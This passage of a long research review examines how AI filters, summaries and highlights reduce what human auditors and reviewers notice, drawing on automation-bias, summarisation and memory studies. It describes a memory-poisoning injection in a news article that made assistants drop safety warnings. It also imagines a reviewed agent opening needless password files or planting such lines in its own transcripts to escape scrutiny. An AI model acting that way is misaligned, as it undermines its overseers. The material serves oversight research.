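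If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the division of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If one has even a slightly higher rate, its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. Suppose patrols discover crime on 10% of visits to neighbourhood A and 8% of visits to B, with ten balls of each colour at the start. Ignoring chance variation, the number of balls for B grows as

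B = 10 × (A / 10)^0.8

When A has 10,000 balls, B has about 2,500, so B gets 20% of the patrols, although a fair split by crime rate would give it 44%. Reaching that point takes about 130,000 visits, so a small difference in rates could take years to distort a real team's work. A large difference would distort it much faster.

In the model, police discover crime only where they patrol, past discoveries alone determine the patrols, and patrols do not affect crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also considered crimes that residents report, and found that these weaken the feedback loop without removing it. In oversight work, complaints and whistleblowers can similarly draw attention to a category the filter ranks low. A team can break the loop by opening some low-ranked records at random.

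### What recommender systems do to variety

Most of the evidence on real ranking loops comes from recommender systems, which suggest films, music or videos based on what people chose before. Many people worry that these systems trap each user in a "filter bubble" of similar material.

Simulations tend to support this. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated systems that retrain on choices their own recommendations had influenced. The simulated users' choices became more alike without becoming better for them. Simulations like this leave out much of what real users do, such as hearing about a film from a friend.

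A large field experiment also found narrowing, but only within each person's listening. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared Spotify users who got personalised podcast recommendations with users who were shown whatever was popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast listening by about 29% and reduced the variety of what each person listened to by about 12%. Variety across all users rose by about 6%, because people's choices differed more from each other's. An audit team might also see more variety across the group if its members used differently tuned filters, but not if they all shared one filter and one query.

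People also narrow their choices without the help of recommendations. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) followed users of the film site MovieLens and found that its recommendations became slightly less varied over time. But the choices of users who took the recommendations narrowed less than those of users who ignored them.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube and used real YouTube videos. They made the recommendations politically balanced or slanted and found little effect on participants' views about policy. This is good evidence against the claim that a recommender quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, but the exposure was too short to rule out a slow effect over years.

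Leung and Urminsky did find that narrow results changed beliefs, but mostly about matters such as caffeine, on which few people have firm convictions. The disagreement matters little for oversight, because an auditor who never sees a contract can't notice anything wrong with it, whatever her opinions. Evidence about what people see is more relevant, and the field studies suggest modest narrowing that depends heavily on the comparison used. Narrowing could be worse in oversight than in entertainment, because a Spotify user can hear about a podcast elsewhere, while an auditor may have no way to reach a ledger except through the filter, which makes her more like the simulated users.

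### Has AI narrowed science?

A much larger study appears to show that AI narrows a whole profession's attention. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. To identify the papers that used AI, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels, scoring 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

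Hao and colleagues then used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Within each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, measured the distance from the centre of each group to its most distant paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. It was also smaller in each of the six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This measure is rather fragile because it depends on the single most distant paper, but the AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure that accounts for the spread of all the papers.

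The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a drop in the number of topics science as a whole covers. A method used in under 1% of papers could hardly have caused a drop that large. There is also some evidence in the other direction, because papers that cite a given AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite a non-AI paper. However, they cite one another 22% less, which Hao and colleagues interpret as many people working separately on the same popular problems.

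Filtering probably doesn't explain much of this. The AI in these papers was mostly a research method, such as a neural network that classifies medical images. Few of the methods that Hao and colleagues list as most common involve choosing what a scientist reads. They checked several possible explanations for the concentration and found that it was connected with the availability of data, but hardly at all with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. Machine learning needs a lot of data, so AI papers cluster where data are plentiful.

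According to the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, scientists who use AI "migrate toward areas with abundant data". That may be true, but the two groups of papers would differ in the same way if nobody had moved and scientists in data-rich areas had been the first to find AI useful. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Tracking the same scientists' topics before and after they adopted AI would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

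An audit team could drift in the same way even if its filter has no faults. If AI can check a million ledger entries overnight but can't read handwritten delivery notes or interview a warehouse manager, the team may spend more of its time on the ledger because the tool produces results there. Improving the filter's recall on the ledger would not help the team find a fraud that is visible only in the warehouse.

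## Summaries: which details survive

Even when a filter forwards the right record, the reviewer often reads only a summary of it. If the summary reduces a 400-step transcript to one paragraph and omits the odd step, the reviewer is no more likely to notice that step than if the filter had rejected the transcript.

### How a language model chooses what to keep

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, choosing each token according to its probability given the record, the instruction and the summary so far. It doesn't have to list and score the record's details first, although models that reason before answering sometimes do something similar.

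The instruction most obviously influences which details survive. A model writes about price and duration if an auditor asks for the main points of a contract, but looks for names if she asks for every clause that names a person. When the instruction is vague, the model includes what summaries usually contain, which it has learned from examples. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent*, explain that developers typically train summarisers on summaries written by people, which favour coherent prose and good coverage of the topic. The trained models tend to keep the gist and lose concrete details.

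Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that models rely more on the beginning of a text, so their summaries are more likely to omit qualifications that appear later. A summary's length also limits how much detail it can include. For example, a ten-sentence summary of a 400-step transcript has one sentence for every 40 steps.

Suppose an agent spends those 400 steps fixing a bug and at step 212 opens a file of customers' passwords that it doesn't need. Summaries of bug fixes usually cover the bug, its cause, the change and the tests. Step 212 fits none of these categories. It is one line in a long record and looks much like the dozens of other times the agent opened a file. The model will probably leave it out of the summary unless it identifies the file as sensitive. If the agent had threatened its user, the summary would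 probably mention it, because a threat is alarming in itself. The details most likely to be lost are those that look ordinary without special knowledge, such as the processor time that failed logins were using on Freund's machine.

### Omission, invention and changed emphasis

A memo might read, "The supplier delivered late twice, and the purchasing manager's brother signed for one delivery." A summary that mentions only the two late deliveries omits the brother's signature. One that mentions five late deliveries contains an invention, and one that says the supplier did well apart from minor delays changes the emphasis. A reader who checks each sentence of the summary against the memo can catch the invention but not the omission, because every sentence in the summary that leaves out the brother is true.

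Many accuracy tests check summaries sentence by sentence, and recent products do fairly well on them. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) analyses 41,331 summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet made from 13,777 news articles. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the model could not verify the rest. In a closer reading of 90 summaries, outright fabrication was rare, and most inaccuracies came from loose rephrasing or added background.

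These results suggest that the summaries invent little, but a summary that left out half the article could still score 100%. The study also found that the summaries reduced unpleasant emotion. That may suit news readers, but the anger in a complaint can make an auditor look closer.

An omission can also make a true statement misleading. If a trial found that a drug helped adults under 60 for 12 weeks, the summary "the drug works" leaves out the age group and the duration, and so overstates the finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. According to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*, summaries were about twice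 as likely to contain generalised conclusions when models were told to stay faithful to the source as when they were simply asked for the main findings.

All the models that Peters and Chin-Yee name are now outdated, so the rates they report are a poor guide to current systems. But they found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away by itself.

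The evidence on changed emphasis also comes from outdated models. Alessa and colleagues had models summarise product reviews and media interviews, then checked whether the tone had changed. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* puts the rate of change at 26.5% for reviews, across six models. For a smaller set of models, Alessa and colleagues report rates of 14.5% to 16% for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 34.5% for the very small Phi-3-mini. The most common change in the reviews was a toning down from positive to neutral.

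Alessa and colleagues also asked 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. But the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people believe a summary that reverses its source, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary summary shifts a reader's judgement.

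### The missing collision

In the most striking case of omission, AI systems summarising videos of a road accident left out the collision. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, gave the systems two 25-second animated videos in which a red car approaches an intersection, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The videos differed mainly in whether the car faced a stop sign or a yield sign.

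According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers gave each video to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) reports that the researchers then coded each summary against a list of 19 important details.

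Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Of the summaries, 65% contained an inaccuracy that the researchers classed as critical, and 60% added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes.

The models may have left out the collision because they failed to detect it. One summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the roadway, which suggests that the model misread the images rather than chose to omit the collision. Many systems process video as a series of still frames, so a brief impact can fall between frames or be hard to recognise in any one of them. Lack of space can't explain the omission, because 300 words is plenty for a 25-second video in which the collision is the only important event.

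If that is the cause, the study is better evidence about video than about text, and a model summarising a written transcript might do much better. The study was also narrow. It used one prompt and two videos of almost the same scene, and Flash-Lite is a cheap model that was already old when the study appeared. The results don't justify expecting 95% of AI summaries to miss the main event. Still, these were widely available products given a simple task, and a reviewer who had only the summary would have no reason to suspect an accident.

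### What a wrong summary did to viewers' memory

Sim and colleagues also tested whether a summary can change what people remember of something they saw themselves. Participants watched one of the videos and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

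The analysis covered 328 people. For some of them, the researchers had edited the summary to describe the wrong sign. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered the critical question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants remembered other details well, and 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or by night. It made no difference whether the researchers said that an AI or a person had written the summary, and Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that trust in AI and familiarity with it did not protect people either.

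Psychologists have known about this effect since the 1970s. SmarterArticles compares the study with 1978 experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident and some then received false information about the sign. The false information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the slides. Sim and colleagues also presented the summary shortly before the test, so their result may be near the largest effect a single wrong detail can have.

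It is also unclear how many memories the summary changed. Some viewers may never have noticed the sign and so believed what they read. Some in the other group probably learned the correct sign from their summary. The gap of 38.8 percentage points therefore measures the difference between reading a correct summary and reading an incorrect one, which is probably larger than the damage to unaided memory.

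The finding matters for a reviewer who reads a raw record and uses an AI summary to write it up two days later. The summary's version could replace what she noticed herself, and then she could no longer reliably check the summary. Sim and colleagues make this argument against relying on a "human in the loop" to correct AI mistakes. But the experiment changed a detail rather than removing one, so it did not test whether leaving an anomaly out of a later summary makes people forget it. That question matters more for unprompted discovery.

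### Summarising before anyone has asked the question

A reviewer can sometimes avoid a bad summary by asking a better question, but not if the system wrote the summary months earlier and nobody goes back to the original. AI agents with long-term memory often condense each conversation into notes, then search only those notes when a question comes up later. An audit department that stores AI summaries of its old cases has the same problem, because it can't know in advance which detail a future case will make important.

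Lei and colleagues measured how much is lost when a summary is written without knowing what will be asked. They took 500 questions about long conversations and found the passage that contained each answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, summarised the passage either without seeing the question or after seeing both the question and its answer, then tried to answer from the summary alone. Seeing both first nearly doubled the overall score, which measured how closely the words of the response matched the correct answer. This is an upper limit on the benefit of foresight, because a summariser that has seen the answer can more or less copy it into the summary. Standard summaries lost a lot of the evidence for questions about when things happened. That is worrying for auditors, because a contract signed a week after the payment may look normal except for its date.

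Summarising with one question in mind loses the answers to other questions, as in the key-value cache tests. Lei and colleagues call this collateral erasure. In their remedy, the summariser writes a separate note for each topic, so that covering one topic does not reduce the space for another. It also learns from examples of notes that proved useful for known questions, then writes similar notes without seeing the question.

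The method raised the average score from 21.3 for the best rival system to 25.0 with Qwen2.5-3B, and from 30.1 to 35.6 with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are small and date from 2024, so a current model might lose fewer details even without the method. The improvement also depends on future questions resembling past ones. In a preliminary test, the researchers only showed the model examples, which helped most when they involved the same type of question as the later one. A fraud team could use this approach to keep the details its investigators usually ask for, but a new kind of fraud might depend on details that no investigator has needed before.

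### A stored preference for short answers

Users can also cause omissions unintentionally by telling an assistant once that they like short answers. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how such a preference affects later answers on other subjects. In each of 100 everyday scenarios, the assistant had a few stored facts about the user and received a question that did not mention the main risk. For example, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer must warn about carbon monoxide.

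Cahyono tested five inexpensive models, most of them recent. With nothing else in memory, between 4% and 16% of their answers missed at least one critical point. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model miss critical points more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 16% to 64%, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 7% to 23% and GPT-6 Luna from 4% to 12%. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers with a missing point gave no sign that anything was missing.

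In another test, the preference came from a news article rather than from the user. The user asked for a summary of the article, which contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line every time as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical point. Gemini's whole answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line and GPT-6 Luna rarely did, and the line did not make either model's answers worse.

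This is especially dangerous in oversight work, where the people or agents under review often write the records. A supplier could put such a line in a contract, and an agent could put one in its own transcript. The assistant might summarize that document accurately but leave warnings out of its later summaries of other documents.

Most of the loss came from answers being shorter. Across all the models, answers written with a stored preference or description of the user missed a critical point 14 percentage points more often, but only 3 points more often when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. A short answer can still include the essentials. With the ordinary preference for brevity, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

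Cahyono tried two fixes in a harder setting, where the assistant's memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers and the user asked it to keep things simple. One was a standing instruction to keep anything that might change the user's choice or put their safety, finances or legal rights at risk, and to say so if the answer omitted details. In the other, the model first listed one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the description of the user's preferences, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. The table gives the share of answers that missed a critical point.

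| Model | Neutral memory | Harder setting, no fix | With the instruction | With two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction mostly led the models to flag omissions. Only 2% to 8% of answers still had an unflagged gap, but much of the missing content was not restored. The two-stage method restored more of it in four of the five models but required one extra model call. Even a note that the summary omits details is useful to an auditor, because it gives them a reason to open the file.

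Two language models judged the answers, and no subject expert checked the scenarios. Cahyono also found little evidence of harm. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and wrote a plan after reading each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed in every condition. A capable model can supply missing facts about carbon monoxide from its training. A human reader may not know those facts, and an auditor can't supply a missing fact that appears only in the record.

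The two-stage method also depends on the model recognising which points are critical. This is realistic for carbon monoxide, which is well described in any model's training data. For an unknown risk, the model may not recognise the relevant detail as critical, and so may leave it off the list.

### How people compare

People leave things out of summaries too, and an overworked analyst may skip the summary. A fair comparison would give people and models the same records and word limit, then count what each left out. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) comes fairly close, because it compares specialists' summaries of medical research with AI ones. Reviewers' comments were often favourable to AI. Some mentioned an "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of summaries they suspected were AI-written. One mistake they associated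 with human writing was a treatment described as "inhalation of 100%", without the word "oxygen".

The same reviewers valued expert judgements without supporting references, such as a remark that it was too early to draw a definite conclusion. A model that sticks closely to its sources would not add such judgements. But the reviewers' comments are impressions and don't establish which side left out more.

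People dropped qualifiers less often than the models of the time. Times Higher Education reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely to produce generalised conclusions as the original, human-written scientific abstracts. ChatGPT-4o was nine times as likely, and Llama 3.3 was 39 times as likely. This is a demanding comparison, since scientists know their own studies well and expect other experts to check what they write. A tired analyst summarising somebody else's report would probably be less careful.

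People's omissions also vary more. If five colleagues summarise the same contract, one may mention the clause that the others thought unimportant. Sim and colleagues ran two models five times on each video, and all but one of the summaries missed the same collision. Generating another AI summary may therefore be a poor substitute for a second reader.

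## Attention: what reviewers miss when a machine points elsewhere

A reviewer can have the complete record on the screen and still miss the problem in it, particularly if a machine has marked something else. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, first with aircraft instruments and later with medical images. Their experiments are the closest evidence there is on whether AI filters stop people from noticing things. But nearly all of them used gauges or pictures instead of documents, and most of the missed targets were of a kind people had been told about.

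### Events the computer did not announce

In the 1990s, cockpit computers were taking over more of the monitoring that pilots used to do. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make automation-related errors. But a pilot who misses a reading might have missed it without the computer too, so in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none.

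Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to track a moving circle, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and how to respond to them. Skitka told this group that the aid made mistakes, while the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, gave a wrong instruction on six and missed the other six.

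The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Blind trust doesn't explain the difference, because the aided students thought the aid announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They also reported trying as hard as the unaided students. On the six events with wrong instructions, they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times even though their instruments contradicted it, which psychologists call a commission error.

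Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. It gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid announced correctly, which more than made up for its losses on the other 12 events. If only the total matters, using the aid is the right choice. But an anomaly that no query covers is always an unannounced event, and the aid only made performance worse on those.

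The conditions were harder than in most oversight work. The students had to do several things at once, and a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, whereas an auditor can return to a ledger the next day.

### A nuclear device beside a tank

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested what happens when a cue to one target appears near a more important one. Sixteen people, half of them from the military, stood in a virtual-reality room and searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow at every tank and half of the mines, but never at a soldier. Occasionally a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The participants had orders to report the device before anything else, and the researchers had adjusted its contrast to make it stand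 out more than the other targets.

People found almost all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank that an arrow pointed to.

Participants who missed the device probably did so because they stopped searching once they had reported a target. The arrow led them to the tank quickly, while a soldier took longer to find, which left more time to come across the device. When people did spot a device near a tank, they spotted it sooner than one near a soldier. The arrow is very unlikely to have made them look in the wrong direction, since it led them to within 15 degrees of the device. An auditor who opens a contract at the clause the filter highlighted, settles that clause and closes the file also has little time to come across anything else.

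The arrows were useful for their own purpose. People found mines much faster with an arrow than without one, and just as accurately.

This was a small experiment, and the tanks differed from the soldiers in more than having an arrow. The device was rare but not wholly unexpected, because the instructions mentioned it and one appeared during practice. People would probably find unknown risks less often than they found the device, with or without an arrow.

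### Marks on medical images

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a medical image that might show disease. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested a simulated version on 47 novices, with marks on 75% of the targets. When a mark was on the wrong item, people were more likely to miss a target elsewhere in the image. Eye tracking showed that they looked at less of the image when marks were present.

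*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) examined whether the accuracy of the marks matters. Its 163 participants looked for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls, partly hidden by grey noise that resembled breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle around one of the 12 letters in every image with a T and in half of the images without a T. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were. The table shows how often each group found the T.

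| | No circles | Circles right 75% of the time | Circles right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle around the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Circle around another letter | – | 42% | 62% |
| All images with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |

The group with accurate circles found the most targets overall but also missed the most when the circle was in the wrong place. The group with inaccurate circles did about as well on those images as people who had no circles, presumably because they had learned to keep searching. If the same is true of AI filters, a filter that is very good at finding what it was asked to find may reduce unprompted discovery more than a mediocre one.

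*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is the best test with practising experts and a commercial product. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software from the company Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked regions in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

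On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers were experienced, and they were looking for a disease they look for every working day.

Surprisingly, false marks were associated with better judgements. On the 14 cancer-free cases that the software had marked, the readers' median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without AI. With AI, only two did, although the software had put three marks on it. Those marks had low scores (35%, 35% and 10%), which may have reassured the readers.

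Another possible explanation, which would make the main result less alarming, is that the readers became more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity without anybody paying less attention. Every reader did the round without AI first, so the study can't rule out that the order caused some of the change. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one company's software and that the readers had little experience of using AI.

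Wrong advice can do as much damage as a missing mark. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Unlike a missing mark, though, a wrong suggestion gives the reader a claim to check and disagree with.

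### How big the loss is

The earlier example of a team with 10,000 transcripts assumed that reviewers who use a filter notice 30% of the anomalies in front of them, instead of 60%. That halving was a guess, and these experiments give a rough check on it.

| Experiment | What people had to find | Found without a misleading or missing cue | Found when the machine pointed elsewhere or gave no cue | Ratio |
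|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Events the aid did not announce | 97% | 59% | 0.61 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Nuclear device | 72% | 53% | 0.74 |
| Moher and colleagues | Letter T without a circle | 63% | 42% | 0.67 |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers the software missed | 71% | 39% | 0.55 |

People found 55% to 74% as many targets as they otherwise would have, so the assumed halving was slightly too pessimistic. With these ratios, the filter in the example would break even by passing on 2.7% to 3.6% of the anomalies, instead of 4%.

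The check is rough because the four tasks have little in common and the researchers designed them to bring out the effect. More importantly, people in all four knew what they were supposed to find. When people aren't looking for a problem, both percentages will probably be lower, and nobody knows what the ratio between them would be.

### Why people miss what the machine leaves unmarked

Reviewers miss things when a machine points elsewhere partly because they search less of the image. Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked longer at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

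Searching only part of an image can be sensible. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, point out that nobody looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen should search the whole room, and that experts generally look at less of an image than beginners do. In one study they cite, radiologists searched an average of only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, yet that area contained 75% of the nodules. But people choose where to look based on where the named target tends to be. A problem equally likely to be anywhere in the lung would be in the searched part only 26% of the time.

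People are also poor judges of what they have searched. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which volunteers looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer may therefore sincerely believe she read a whole transcript when she did not.

Searching less can't be the whole explanation, because people often miss things they have looked at. Eye tracking showed that clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules had never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed. They had glanced at another 25%, and had looked at the remaining 45% for longer, or repeatedly, before wrongly deciding to report nothing. Eye movements also changed little in the study by Taib and colleagues. On cancers that the AI missed, readers' fixations (pauses of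 the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or about 6%. That alone seems too small to explain a loss of 32 percentage points in sensitivity.

People may also stop searching too early. In an earlier experiment by Moher, some images contained a conspicuous item that was never the target. People gave up sooner on images with this item but no target, and missed the target more often when there was one, even though the item gave them no good reason to stop. Stopping early and searching less of the image are separate effects that do not always occur together. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found that people looked at less of an image when it had marks, but did not find the differences in response time that usually accompany early stopping.

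Marks can also take up review time, which leaves less for everything else when a reviewer's hours are fixed. AuntMinnie reports that in the 2026 mammography study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no visible marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a task that resembled baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%.

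Expert readers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The message matters* cites research that found this prevalence effect among expert mammographers in a clinic, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of screening cases. Rarity also makes marks more harmful. Most early experiments with marks put a target in half of the images, far more than in real screening. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tracked people's eyes during an artificial mammography task with rarer targets, and found that ordinary marks impaired the search for unmarked targets more than in the earlier experiments. An interactive system did not impair the search in this way, so how a machine presents its cues matters.

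An AI filter can reduce the prevalence effect for the problem it looks for. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, and a filter passes on 1,000 transcripts, including all 20. The prevalence of deception in what the reviewers read rises from 0.2% to 2%, which gives them more practice at spotting it and should make them better at it. But an anomaly unrelated to deception is as rare in those 1,000 transcripts as in the full set, so the reviewers get no extra practice at finding it.

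Even for the named problem, the improvement may be modest. Jeremy Wolfe, who also led the 2005 study, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of screened women have breast cancer and AI removes half of the exams, the prevalence among the rest is still only 0.8%.

### Problems nobody is looking for

In most of these experiments, people missed something they were trying to find. Unprompted discovery requires noticing something without looking for it. Psychologists study failures to do this separately, as inattentional blindness, which means not noticing something unexpected and fully visible while concentrating on a task. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how often a team in white shirts passes a basketball. About half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

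*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) collects cases in which this may have happened to doctors. Of 12 ophthalmologists asked to look for signs of one kind of eye cancer, 11 missed the signs of iron poisoning from a metal fragment. In another study, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of brain scans missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. Naming a problem clearly makes people much better at finding it, which is a strong argument for queries but also a reason to worry about problems nobody has named.

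What people notice depends on what they are concentrating on. Volunteers who tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while those who tracked white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. An auditor checking for duplicate invoices may therefore notice two suspiciously similar invoices but overlook who approved them.

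It is unclear whether hiring sharper people would solve this. Hults and colleagues report that standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predict who notices unexpected objects, although they predict performance on many other attention tasks. The evidence on experience is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. But in a well-known experiment, about 83% of radiologists missed a small gorilla that researchers had put in a lung scan. Experience may help more when the unexpected thing is relevant to the job, as a gun is in a traffic stop.

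All of these studies involved images or scenes. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to document review. Ninety physicians each read four written radiology reports, with three minutes per report to describe the abnormalities and suggest a next step. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place line into the body of one report, between two sentences about bones. For 46 physicians, the line was "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", which belongs in an eye examination and can't come from a scan of the chest and abdomen. The other 44 got a line from the television series *Doctor Who* that began "Don't blink, don't even blink".

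Three-quarters of the second group noticed the television quote, but only 21.7% of the first group noticed the misplaced eye examination. Senior doctors did not do significantly better than trainees. The television quote was a much easier test because it obviously came from somewhere else. The lower figure is more relevant to oversight work, because a bribe in a ledger or an unnecessary file access in a transcript looks like an ordinary entry.

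The 43 physicians who noticed one of the two lines also did very little about it. Only one mentioned contacting the radiology department. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. A stray television quote might need no follow-up, but it could also mean that parts of two patients' files had been mixed up.

The 21.7% may understate how many physicians noticed the line. Kates and colleagues counted only physicians who marked or mentioned it, and some may have seen it as a harmless, normal finding not worth reporting. Hults and colleagues would not accept the study as a strict test of inattentional blindness, since their criteria require researchers to ask people directly whether they saw the object or to record an action that clearly shows they did. They also want the main task to be unrelated to the unexpected object, whereas these physicians were looking for abnormalities.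 The difference between not seeing an anomaly and not mentioning it matters less to an audit manager, because an unreported anomaly is lost in both cases.

The study by Kates and colleagues involved no AI. The physicians read complete reports without marks or summaries, and most still missed the eye examination. This low detection rate is the realistic baseline for an AI filter. A person with a question in mind already overlooks a lot, whether the question comes from a manager or from a filter's settings. Giving half of the physicians reports with AI highlights would show how much the highlights add to what they overlook, but no one seems to have run that experiment.

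### The MASAI screening trial

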